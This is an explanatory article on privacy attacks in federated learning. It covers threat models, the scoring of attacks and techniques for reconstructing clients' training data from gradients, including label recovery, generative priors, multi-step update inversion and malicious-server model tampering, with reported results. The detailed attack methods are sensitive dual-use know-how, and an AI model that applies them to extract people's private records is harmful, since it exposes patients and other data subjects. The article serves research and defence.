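# Privacy leakage from gradients and class prototypes in federated learning

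## What do clients send in federated learning, and who can see it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, called clients, without gathering that data in one place. Each client keeps its own examples, trains on them locally and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results from all the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where people's photos and typed messages make good training data but are often too private or too bulky to upload. The survey *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this "cross-device" training, in which the server picks hundreds or thousands of phones per round, from "cross-silo" training among perhaps five to ten hospitals or data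 centres.

The privacy argument for federated learning is that raw data stays with the client. McMahan and colleagues reasoned that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. This is true, but that smaller amount of information can still include a patient's scan. They also noted that when a model's inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words a user has typed. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), the basic method has no formal guarantee of privacy. Such a guarantee usually comes from differential privacy, which relies on added noise. Yet the background section of *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey largely about attacks and defences, states that updates "do not reflect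 private or personal information about the users".

Some newer methods send a much smaller message, one average feature vector per class, and people often describe them as more private. Whether they are more private depends on what the message contains and who reads it.

### One round with two hospitals

Suppose hospital A has 300 labelled chest scans, hospital B has 100, and they want to train a shared classifier. The server starts the round by sending both hospitals the current model, which is a long list of weights. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example tracks only one weight, currently 1.000.

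In the simplest scheme, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, each hospital runs its scans through the model and computes a gradient. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the average error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Suppose A gets 0.4 for the weight in question and B gets −0.2. Each hospital sends its whole gradient, one number per weight, and the server averages the two in proportion to the number of scans: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × (−0.2) = 0.25. The server then multiplies this average by a step size (the learning rate) of 0.1 and subtracts the result, 0.025, from the weight. The new value is 0.975, and the next round begins.

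FedSGD needs many rounds, and communication is the main constraint on phones. McMahan and colleagues therefore proposed FedAvg, in which each client does more work before it reports back. In their experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Each hospital splits its scans into small batches, takes a gradient step on each batch, and repeats this for several epochs, or full passes through its data. With five epochs and batches of 20, A takes 75 steps and B takes 25. Suppose A's copy of the weight ends at 0.90 and B's at 1.04. The hospitals can send either these new weights or the changes, −0.10 and +0.04, because the server knows the starting weight and can compute one from the other. The weighted average change is −0.065, so the new weight is 0.935.

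The term "model update" covers both messages, and both have the same length, which is 1,663,370 numbers for one of the small digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained. After a single step, the weight change is the gradient times the learning rate with the sign flipped, so a server that knows the learning rate can calculate the gradient. After 75 steps, however, the change is a sum of 75 gradients, each from a different batch and most computed at weights the server never saw. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, found that taking many steps is enough by itself to give some resistance to attacks that search for inputs whose gradient matches the one received.

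### Encoders, embeddings and class prototypes

A classification network has two parts. The encoder turns an input into a feature vector, and the classifier head turns that vector into a score for each class. In the digit network above, the encoder is everything up to and including the layer of 512 units, and the head is the last layer, which scores the ten digits. The feature vector for an input is called its embedding, and here it is 512 numbers long. Inputs of the same class tend to have similar embeddings, because the head must distinguish the classes using only the embedding.

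A class prototype is the average of a client's embeddings for one class. Suppose three of hospital A's scans show pneumonia, and a toy encoder with three outputs gives them the embeddings (2, 0, 4), (4, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1). The sum is (9, 3, 6), and dividing by three gives the prototype (3, 1, 2). In symbols, if D is the set of the client's examples of the class and f is the encoder,

prototype = (1/|D|) × Σ f(x), summed over every x in D.

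In *FedProto* (Tan, Long and colleagues, 2021), clients send only these averages, not weights or gradients. The server combines the clients' prototypes for each class into a global prototype and sends it back to every client. If hospital B has a single pneumonia scan with embedding (7, 1, 2), that embedding is B's prototype, and weighting the average by number of scans gives a global prototype of (4, 1, 2).

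### Who can see the messages

Four observers matter. The table sets out what each one sees under the two kinds of exchange, before anyone adds encryption or noise.

| Observer | Clients send model updates | Clients send prototypes | Does it know the encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Each client's update in every round, and the global model | Each client's prototypes, often with example counts | With updates, yes. With prototypes, only if the server supplied the encoder or it is public |
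| Malicious server | The same, and it can change the model it sends out | The same, and it can change the global prototypes it sends back | As above; where it supplies the encoder, it can also tamper with it |
| Peer | The global model, in the rounds it joins | The global prototypes | With updates, yes. With prototypes, it knows its own, which may differ from the others' |
| Eavesdropper | Any message it intercepts | Any message it intercepts | Only if it intercepts the model's weights or the encoder is public |

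An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. A malicious server may also break the protocol, for example by changing the model's weights or architecture so that the updates reveal more. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) adds that such a server can send a custom model to one targeted client. Guo and colleagues judge attacks that alter the model to be effective but easy to detect, and recommend that clients check the model they receive before training on it.

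The last column matters most for prototypes. A prototype is a point in the encoder's own coordinates, so only someone who has the encoder can run a candidate image through it and measure how close the result comes to the prototype. When clients send model updates, the server already has the encoder, which it distributes as part of the model. In FedProto, clients can have different architectures and never transmit their weights, so the server may not know their encoders. But if a client starts from a public pretrained network, an attacker can download the same network and use it to approximate the client's encoder, at least early in training.

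A peer sees only combined results, but in a two-hospital system these can reveal the other hospital's contribution. Hospital A knows that the average change was −0.065 and that its own was −0.10. If it also knows the 3:1 weighting, it can solve for B's change: (−0.065 + 0.075) / 0.25 = 0.04. It can similarly subtract three times its own prototype, (3, 1, 2), from four times the global prototype, (4, 1, 2), to get (7, 1, 2), the embedding of B's only pneumonia scan. With more clients, A recovers only the total of everyone else's contributions. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that a client will struggle to trace a record to a particular other client without extra knowledge. A malicious peer can also upload a poisoned model that makes other clients' later updates more revealing.

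Eavesdroppers are outsiders who read traffic between a client and the server. Bai and colleagues count them as a threat, while *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* excludes them because it assumes everyone encrypts their connections. That assumption is reasonable for a well-run system, but encrypting the connection doesn't hide the messages from the server, which has to decrypt them to use them.

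Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' messages. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) describe one design in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. Each pair of clients agrees on random numbers, which one client adds to its message and the other subtracts. Each message then looks random on its own, but the random numbers cancel in the sum.

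### What can leak

The most direct harm is reconstruction, in which an attacker recovers a training input such as a scan or a typed sentence. Gradient inversion does this from a model update. Prototype inversion searches for an input whose embedding matches a prototype, or trains a decoder to produce one. A convincing image does not prove the attack succeeded, because it may show a typical member of the class that resembles no particular patient. According to Guo and colleagues, gradient attacks that search through the inputs of a pretrained image generator produce images of high visual quality but do not recover the originals.

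In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to learn only whether it was in the training data. This can matter a great deal, since a record's presence in the training set of a cancer model may imply that the patient has cancer. Bai and colleagues distinguish this record-level attack from a source-level one, which tries to identify the client that held the record. If several hospitals train a COVID-19 model together, an attacker who identifies the source also learns where the patient went for treatment, and so roughly where they live.

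Property inference targets facts about a dataset as a whole. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on bitcoin logs. An attacker could use the classifier to work out whether the machines that generated the logs had patches for two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, even though nobody had trained it to report that.

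Federated learning can also reveal which classes a client holds and how many examples it has of each. This gets less attention than reconstruction, but prototype exchange can disclose it without any attack. A client with no examples of a class has no prototype to send for it, so the prototypes it sends show which classes it holds. FedProto's averaging formula weights each client by its number of examples per class, so a server that applies it needs those counts. If the classes are diagnoses, the server learns how many cases of a rare disease each hospital has. Sharing model updates can also disclose how much data a client has. In the set-up of Bonawitz and colleagues, the server would see each phone's total number of examples along with its gradient if secure aggregation did not hide both.

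### Scoring an attack

Researchers usually score reconstructed images with three measures. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), on attacks against image models, still reports all three.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares a reconstructed image with the original pixel by pixel. It expresses the mean squared error (MSE) between them on a logarithmic scale in decibels: PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX²/MSE), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value. A higher PSNR means a closer match. On a 0–255 scale, a root-mean-square error of 25.5 gives 20 dB and an error of 2.55 gives 40 dB.

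The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images on average brightness, contrast, and how closely their pixel values rise and fall together. Identical images score 1.

Both measures can miss differences that people notice. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out that blurring an image changes its appearance a lot but produces only a small pixel distance. Their alternative, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), feeds both images through a neural network and compares the activations. According to *AEROBLADE* (2024), LPIPS scales the activations at several layers by learned weights, takes the differences, averages them over the image and adds up the layers, so a lower score means a closer match. Zhang and colleagues calibrated the measure on a dataset of 484,000 human judgements.

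None of the three measures can establish whether a reconstruction has exposed anything. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, asked five people per image whether they could recognise what a reconstruction showed. They ranked 14 attacked models by how much people recognised and compared that ranking with each measure's ranking. Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. LPIPS probably does so poorly here because its makers fitted it to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original, and a reconstruction can be far from its original and still plainly show a dog. Fixed cut-offs on these measures have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues mention work that counts an image as leaked above a PSNR of, for example, 16 dB, but also work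 in which reconstructions below 12 dB still improved the accuracy of models trained on them.

A membership inference attack scores each candidate example and flags those above a threshold as members. The true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. The area under this curve, the ROC-AUC, is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

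Carlini and colleagues object that average accuracy hides the cases that matter. An attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time on every user, but only the first exposes anyone. Averages can also make an attack look more effective at identifying members than it is. A simple attack that flags examples with low error was 60% accurate against an image classifier because it was good at recognising non-members, but it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%.

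The second measure is therefore the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, a 1% false-positive rate means that ten non-members are wrongly identified as members. Blind guessing at that rate would also correctly identify about ten members. An attack that identifies 100 members has a true-positive rate of 10%, and its correct identifications outnumber its wrong ones ten to one. Carlini and colleagues prefer a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. In a test set this size, however, 0.1% is a single non-member, so 1% is more practical for small clients, although it is a laxer standard.

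## How can a gradient be turned back into training data?

A client computes its gradient from its private examples and model weights that the server already knows. To recover the examples, the server has to reverse that calculation. This takes a single division for some layers, but for most image networks the server has to search, adjusting a candidate input until it would produce the gradient the client sent.

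### Exact recovery from a fully connected layer

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, sums the results and adds another number, the bias. For the whole layer this is z = Wx + b, where x is the input, W holds the weights, b holds the biases and z is the output.

For example, a neuron with three inputs might receive the training example x = (2, 5, 1). The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, might rise at a rate of 0.4 per unit of the neuron's output z. This rate is the neuron's error signal. Increasing the bias by a small amount increases z by the same amount, so the bias gradient is also 0.4. Increasing the first weight has twice that effect on z, because the weight multiplies an input of 2, so its gradient is 0.8. The full weight gradient is (0.8, 2.0, 0.4). The server receives both gradients and can divide the weight gradient by the bias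 gradient to recover the exact input, (0.8, 2.0, 0.4) / 0.4 = (2, 5, 1), without needing the label. The division fails only if the error signal is zero.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that this works wherever the layer sits in the network. If only fully connected layers come before it, the server can repeat the calculation layer by layer until it reaches the original input. But most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and *ARES* (2026) points out that the division recovers only the direct input to a fully connected layer. If a classifier's head is a single fully connected layer, that input is the embedding, so the gradient from a single example reveals its embedding, plus any further information in the other layers' gradients. Geiping and colleagues conclude that recovering an image from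 its gradient is strictly easier than recovering it from its embedding.

### Batches mix the inputs, and ReLU can separate them

Clients usually average the gradient over a batch. Suppose the batch also contains the example (6, 1, 3), with an error signal of 0.1. The average bias gradient is now 0.25 and the average weight gradient is (0.7, 1.05, 0.35). Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2.8, 4.2, 1.4), a mix of 80% of the earlier example and 20% of the new one, in proportion to their error signals.

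Many networks follow the layer with ReLU, a function that replaces negative outputs with zero. If an example gives a neuron a negative z, a tiny change in that neuron's weights leaves its output at zero, so the example adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. For a neuron with weights (0, 1, 0) and bias −3, the example (2, 5, 1) gives z = 2 and the example (6, 1, 3) gives z = −2. Only the first contributes to the gradient, so the division returns (2, 5, 1) exactly. For another neuron, with weights (1, 0, 0) and bias −4, only (6, 1, 3) gives a positive z, so the division returns that example.

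Geometry limits how many examples an attack can isolate this way. Each neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary through the space of possible inputs, so it can isolate an example only if a flat boundary can separate that example from all the others. This is impossible for an example in the middle of the data. Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) show in *Cutting Through Privacy* that if n points are drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions, the expected number that any such attack can isolate grows no faster than n^((d−1)/(d+1)). The limit is tightest for tables with few columns. With three columns, it grows as the square root of n, so a batch 100 times larger raises it only tenfold.

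This limit applies only to attacks that need each example alone on one side of a boundary. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, avoid it by borrowing from Luby transform codes, which rebuild a file from packets that each combine several pieces of it. A decoder for these codes starts with a packet that holds only one piece and subtracts that piece from every other packet containing it, which leaves more packets with a single piece. Their passive attack used one FedSGD round on an honestly trained network and recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128.

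### Gradient matching

Where division gives only an embedding or a mixture, the server can search for the input itself. It looks for the candidate x′ that minimises

D(∇L(x′, y), g) + λR(x′).

Here g is the gradient the client sent, and ∇L(x′, y) is the gradient the same model gives for the candidate x′ with label y. D measures the distance between the two. R is the image prior, a penalty on candidates that do not look like images, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

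A model with one weight shows how the loop works. The model predicts wx, with w = 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and a label of 1. The gradient with respect to w is then (x − 1)x. Suppose the server receives a gradient of 6 and starts from the guess x′ = 2.

1. It computes the candidate's gradient: (2 − 1) × 2 = 2.
2. It measures the squared distance from the real one: (2 − 6)² = 16.
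3. It works out which way to move x′ to shrink that distance, and takes a small step, say to 2.24. The gradient is now 2.78 and the squared distance is 10.4.
4. It repeats this until the distance stops falling, which happens at x′ = 3, where (3 − 1) × 3 = 6.

However, x′ = −2 also gives a gradient of 6, and a search that started from −1 would end there. The gradient alone doesn't determine which answer is right. But if x is the brightness of a pixel, it cannot be negative, which rules out −2. Image priors similarly use outside knowledge to narrow the candidates for whole pictures. A real gradient has millions of entries and constrains the input far more tightly, but large batches and well-trained models make the input ambiguous again.

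Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) introduced this form of gradient matching in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. They used squared distance and no image prior, and started from random noise for both the image and the label. The search recovered digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces almost pixel for pixel. They also attacked BERT, a language model, by searching over word vectors and then replacing each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary. After 30 iterations, they had recovered sentences from a conference website almost completely. Batches took longer to recover because every ordering of the same examples gives the same gradient, and eight examples have 40,320 orderings. Updating one dummy example at a time made the search converge.

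These results came from favourable conditions. The search differentiates a gradient, so it needs a network with smooth second derivatives. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the smoother sigmoid function and removed strides, the steps by which convolutional layers skip pixels. All their networks had random, untrained weights. They called their method the first to obtain training data from gradients, although Geiping and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered a single image from a four-layer network.

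Geiping and colleagues adapted the search to more realistic networks. They argued that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already fits an example, while its direction carries information about the content. They therefore replaced squared distance with cosine distance, which ignores length. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Their image prior was total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle.

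On small CIFAR-10 photographs, the older approach was much better on the untrained, smooth network Zhu and colleagues had designed it for, with an average PSNR of 46 dB against 18 dB. On a trained ResNet, a standard image classifier, the new approach did better, with 14 dB against 7 dB. Geiping and colleagues changed the optimiser and added the prior at the same time, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from cosine distance. When larger images were reconstructed from trained networks, they looked more like typical members of their class, which made a capercaillie's feathers bluer, and some objects moved or appeared twice.

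### Reading labels from the last layer

Searching for the image and the label together is harder than searching for the image alone, and Zhu and colleagues' method often recovered the wrong label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the label of a single example can be found without a search.

A classifier normally turns its class scores into probabilities and trains with cross-entropy loss. The error signal for each class is then the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is the true one. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the true class is the one with 0.2. The error signals are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Only the true class has a negative error signal, however accurate the model is. If the last layer has biases, their gradient consists of these error signals. If it has none, the weight gradient for each class is the error signal times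 the embedding. After a ReLU, the embedding has no negative entries, so the sign still reveals the label. Choosing the class with the negative sign gave the correct label every time on three image datasets, where the joint search had found it in 79–90% of cases.

For a batch, the bias gradient for a class is the average predicted probability of that class minus the fraction of the batch that belongs to it. Suppose four scans give an average pneumonia probability of 0.3 and the gradient is −0.2. The fraction must be 0.5, so two of the four scans show pneumonia. The server does not see the average probability, but it can estimate it. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) describes iLRG, a method that makes such an estimate and then solves linear equations for the number of examples in each class. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) lists other methods, including one for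 batches in which classes repeat. Encrypting part of the gradient may not prevent this, since *GDBR* (2024) recovered the class counts of a batch from partly encrypted gradients.

Most later attacks recover the labels before they search for the images, and many experiments simply assume that the attacker has them.

### Generative models as priors

A generative model captures much more about images than total variation, which reflects only that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, used a generator that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. The server searches for a code whose image produces a gradient that matches the client's gradient. The code is much shorter than the image, so the server has far fewer possibilities to search. Jeon and colleagues also found that an attacker without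 a suitable generator could train one from the gradients seen over many rounds. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* applies the same kind of search to vision transformers that clients fine-tune by training a small set of added weights.

This approach can recover only images that the fixed generator is able to produce. Guo and colleagues describe two ways around this limit. An attacker can adjust the generator's weights during the attack, which recovers pixel-level detail, but in their tests this worked only on networks with sigmoid activations. Alternatively, the attacker can train a model to turn gradients directly into images, which requires an auxiliary dataset.

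Recent attacks use generative models to correct the search rather than to confine it. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that gradient matching on large batches tends to return noisy versions of the right images. The attacker first runs an existing attack on public images similar to the client's, producing pairs of noisy reconstructions and clean originals. The attacker uses these pairs to train a diffusion model, a kind of network that removes noise, to undo that attack's errors, then applies the model during the real attack. This raised perceptual similarity to the originals by up to 46% on DreamSim, a newer measure that Carletti and colleagues prefer because it agrees better with human judgement than the usual ones. The method needs public data that resembles the private data, which is easier to find for faces than for a rare disease.

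Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026), in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser*, use a flow-matching model. Such a model learns how to move a noisy image, step by step, towards a realistic one. If an image already looks realistic, the model proposes only a small movement, so the size of the proposed movement can serve as a measure of how unrealistic a candidate is. The attack adds this to the objective as a penalty:

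cosine distance + λ × (size of the proposed movement)² + σ × total variation.

The search still runs over pixels, so it can reach any image, and strong evidence from the gradient can outweigh the penalty. On CIFAR-10 the attack averaged 20.9 dB, compared with 18.3 dB for the best earlier method tested and 11.4 dB for one that searches a generator's latent codes. Baglin and colleagues emphasise that their model was trained on unrelated images from ImageNet, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but not for their other test set, Tiny-ImageNet, which is a subset of ImageNet. The gain on Tiny-ImageNet was only 0.3 dB in any case.

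### Updates from several local steps

Everything so far assumes that the server has a gradient computed at known weights. In FedAvg, after hospital A takes 75 local steps, the server has only the total change in the weights.

One response is for the server to simulate the client's whole training procedure on candidate images, adjusting the images until the simulated training ends at the same weights as the client's. The computation required grows with every local step.

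A response that needs less computation is to look for one set of weights that represents the whole path. The surrogate method, SME, assumes that at some point on the straight line between the starting and final weights, the true data would give a gradient nearly parallel to the total change. For hospital A's weight, which went from 1.000 to 0.90, the halfway point would be 0.95. The attack adjusts the position along the line and the candidate images at the same time. Baglin and colleagues build on this method too.

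Using the gradient at a single point is still an approximation. The update is an average of gradients along a path. This average equals the gradient at the average point only if the gradient changes linearly with the weights, which it generally does not in a neural network. The path can also curve away from the straight line. In *NL-SME*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore let the central point move off the line, with a penalty for doing so, and average the gradients at two points on either side of it. They tested this on CIFAR-100, with 50 private images in batches of 10. The table gives the average PSNR.

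| Where the attack computes its candidate gradient | 100 local steps | 250 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| At the starting weights | 14.9 dB | 12.0 dB |
| At one point on the line (SME) | 21.5 dB | 18.2 dB |
| At two points around a movable centre (NL-SME) | 26.1 dB | 23.9 dB |

The two-point attack computes twice as many gradients per iteration as SME, but it still led by 4.65 dB at 100 local steps when both had the same number of gradient computations. Taking many local steps therefore protects much less against an attack designed for them than against one that treats the update as a single gradient. However, the main experiments helped the attacker by providing the correct labels and using networks with random initial weights, so they don't show how well attacks work without that help.

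### What a malicious server can add

A passive server has to work with whatever mixture of examples the client's batch produces, but a malicious server can choose the weights at which the client computes its gradient so that the examples don't mix.

An attacker can put an extra fully connected layer at the front of the network. Each neuron in it measures the same property, such as an image's brightness, but becomes active above a different threshold. Suppose a batch holds images with brightness 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and two neurons have thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron is active for the images at 0.5 and 0.8, and the second only for the image at 0.8. Subtracting the second neuron's gradient from the first's leaves the contribution of the image at 0.5. Dividing the weight part of that difference by the bias part recovers the image.

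Other attacks change only the weights, not the architecture. For example, a server can lower the model's confidence in one class so that examples of that class produce very large gradients and swamp the rest of the batch. According to Guo and colleagues, weight-only attacks return the original input directly only if the network begins with a fully connected layer. Otherwise they isolate one example's gradient, and the server still has to run gradient matching on it, which is much easier than matching a whole batch. *ARES* proposes an active attack that keeps the architecture intact and handles large batches by treating recovery as a sparse inversion problem, in which most of the unknown values are zero.

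### Certifying that a recovered record is correct

Attackers normally cannot tell which of their reconstructions are right. They can at least look at a reconstructed photograph to judge it, but in a table, the mixture (2.8, 4.2, 1.4) from the earlier example looks as plausible as the two real records it combines. This has encouraged a belief that tabular data is safer. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) challenges that belief with an attack in which a malicious server can test whether its reconstructions are correct.

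The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. This projects the client's records onto one direction and divides that direction at a series of thresholds. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons leaves the sum of the records between their two thresholds, each multiplied by its error signal. The other records cancel only if each produces the same error signal at both neurons, up to a factor that the server knows. The server ensures this by choosing later layers whose ReLU units never change state, for example by making all the weights and biases in those layers positive.

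An empty slice between two cuts gives a vector of zeros, and the server can ignore it from then on. It is harder to distinguish a slice with one record from a slice with several. The attack in *Cutting Through Privacy*, from an overlapping team, could not do this. It kept halving every occupied slice down to a width chosen in advance. Two records closer together than that width stayed mixed, and the server had no warning of this.

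The 2026 attack changes the final layer's weights at random between rounds, which changes every record's error signal. Suppose a slice contains only (2, 5, 1), and its error signal goes from 0.4 to 0.2. The slice's vector goes from (0.8, 2.0, 0.4) to (0.4, 1.0, 0.2), so it shrinks but keeps its direction. Now suppose (6, 1, 3) is in the slice too, and its signal goes from 0.1 to 0.3. The vector goes from (1.4, 2.1, 0.7) to (2.2, 1.3, 1.1), which points somewhere else. (These figures leave out the division by batch size, which cancels.)

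In practice the server also adds cuts inside each occupied slice in every round. It then checks whether the old vector is a weighted sum of the new, smaller slices' vectors. If it is, then with probability 1 each occupied new slice holds exactly one record. The proof assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent, so the server would mistake two identical records for one. Once the server has isolated a record, it recovers the features by the usual division. It then finds the target value, such as the person's income, that reproduces the observed gradient.

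The main test used a client with 2,048 census records from California. The client trained a three-layer fully connected network to predict income and sent one gradient per round, computed on all its data. The new attack recovered all 2,048 records within 11 rounds and had certified every one by round 12, with no false reconstructions. The 2025 attack needed 20 rounds even with the ideal slice width, which a real attacker would not know. After four rounds, the 2025 attack had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records, more than the new attack had by then, but it had also produced about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart. When the width was too large, about 8% of its reconstructions stayed wrong however long it ran.

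Results on other data were mostly similar. On house sales from King County, Washington, where records lie closer together, the new attack again recovered every record within 11 rounds. The older attack, when its width was too large, found at most 1,000 records and produced about 420 false ones. The new attack also recovered a full set of CIFAR-10 images in 12 rounds. On smartphone motion data with 561 features per record, rounding errors prevented both attacks from achieving full recovery.

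Local training breaks one of the certificate's assumptions. When a client takes several steps, its weights drift, and records no longer stay neatly between the cuts. Diana, Xu and colleagues replaced the exact test with one that tolerates some noise and attacked a client with 1,024 records for 30 rounds. With two local steps per round, the attack recovered about 804 records correctly and accepted 182 false ones. With 40, it recovered about 259 and accepted 27 false ones. The learning rate was only 0.0001, which limits the drift. The attack also needs the same client to take part round after round and to accept a first layer in which every neuron has identical weights, which a simple check of the received model would reveal.

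## How much do gradients leak in realistic training?

Most of the passive attacks described so far were tested in conditions that favoured the attacker. They targeted small images or networks with random weights, and the attacker often knew the labels. The survey *SoK* (Du, 2024) describes the threat to practical systems as limited. Results from more recent experiments are mixed, and depend mainly on the network, how the client trains it, and whether the server can tamper with it.

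### Passive attacks on current image models

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough negative result in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They assume an honest-but-curious server, but almost every other condition favours the attack. In the main tests, the client computes one gradient on one image and the server knows the label. They also switched off dropout, the random disabling of units during training. They ran each attack several times, tuned its settings at length and looked for target images that were easy to recover.

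Valadi and colleagues attacked five classifiers trained on ImageNet at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. Only Swin-T, a transformer, leaked recognisable structure. Its reconstructions showed coarse shapes and rough colours, and had an SSIM of 0.387. Swin-T's successor, SwinV2-T (0.338), and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T (0.343) leaked only traces of overall colour. Reconstructions from MaxViT-T (0.214) and ViT-B/16 (0.017) were almost entirely noise. Matching colour alone can raise SSIM, so the researchers also judged the images by eye. When they added a second image to the batch, Swin-T's score fell to 0.108.

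Valadi and colleagues also attacked three object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture. All three resisted the attack at a batch size of one when clients trained them normally. To find out why, the researchers mixed the true image with random noise in varying proportions. At each mixture, they compared a small step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. In 97% of the comparisons on YOLOv8-nano, at least one random step improved the gradient match more than the step towards the true image did. The gradient match therefore gives almost no guidance to a search that starts from noise.

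That figure fell to 0% when the client ran batch normalisation in inference mode, and the attack then recovered faint but visible structure. Batch normalisation is a layer that shifts and rescales each channel of activations. In training mode it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the scaling depends on the private images and the gradient is harder to invert. In inference mode it uses the same stored averages for every input. An experiment that computes gradients in inference mode can therefore find leakage that would not occur when a client trains normally.

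Batch normalisation can also help the attacker, because clients often return its stored averages along with their update. With the default setting, each new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's mean. If the server sends out an average of 2.0 and receives 2.3, the client's batch mean must have been 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. Valadi and colleagues used these exact values to guide an attack on a ResNet-18 with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, and SSIM rose from 0.030 to 0.054. The reconstructions kept some recognisable content when the network normalised before each convolution, but the attack recovered nothing meaningful when the network normalised afterwards.

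Valadi and colleagues tested only one target per setting and chose the ImageNet target using Swin-T, which may exaggerate Swin-T's leakage relative to the other models. They excluded attackers with a trained generative model. They also warn that medical-imaging projects often use small convolutional networks and low-resolution images, which resemble the set-ups they found vulnerable. The results for ViT-B/16 are therefore little reassurance for two hospitals training a small network on chest scans.

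### A passive attack on larger batches

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a more worrying conclusion in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*. They surveyed federated learning studies and software to find typical settings, then tested a passive attack called FedLeak in those settings. FedLeak matches only the largest half of the gradient entries by magnitude. It also compares the slope at the current candidate with the slope slightly further on, which keeps the search from overshooting. The server infers the labels itself and has no batch-normalisation statistics or generative model.

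Against a small pretrained network, ResNet10, with batches of 64, FedLeak averaged 22.2 dB on skin-lesion photographs, 19.0 dB on ImageNet and 16.1 dB on microscope slides of lung and colon tissue. The best competing method, which relies on a generative model, averaged 11.5, 13.0 and 10.3 dB, respectively. Fan and colleagues then made the task harder by having each client take several local steps on the tissue slides, in batches of 16. FedLeak's score fell from 18.4 dB after one step to 15.6 dB after four and 13.6 dB after twelve.

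Twelve steps are roughly one pass through a client's 200 slides. Three volunteers compared reconstructions with the originals and found strong overlap in content for 20.4% of them, against 0.35% for the rival. At that rate, a client that trains on 192 slides would expose about 39 in recognisable form. The scoring may be generous, because Fan and colleagues used the most similar reconstruction for each original, and slides of the same tissue tend to look alike.

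### Missing information or a failed search?

The two teams disagree about why attacks fail. Fan and colleagues think that a gradient almost always identifies its image, and that older searches failed to find it. Their ResNet10 for handwritten digits has about 4.9 million weights, so its gradient provides about 4.9 million equations, far more than the 100,352 unknown pixel values in a batch of 128 digits. They also found that on a small network, the older attack iDLG stopped at images whose gradients were 0.15 to 0.20 away from the true one, whereas adding visible noise to the true image moved the gradient by less than 0.1. iDLG therefore failed because it didn't match the true gradient, not because it found a different image with the same gradient.

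Valadi and colleagues think the gradient itself often contains too little usable information. They started the attack's search from the true image mixed with noise, which is more help than any realistic attacker would have. On CIFAR-10, attacks on Swin-T and SwinV2-T succeeded from every starting point. For ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the result was only about as good as the starting image. With MaxViT-T, for example, LPIPS worsened from 0.014 to 0.131 as the share of noise increased.

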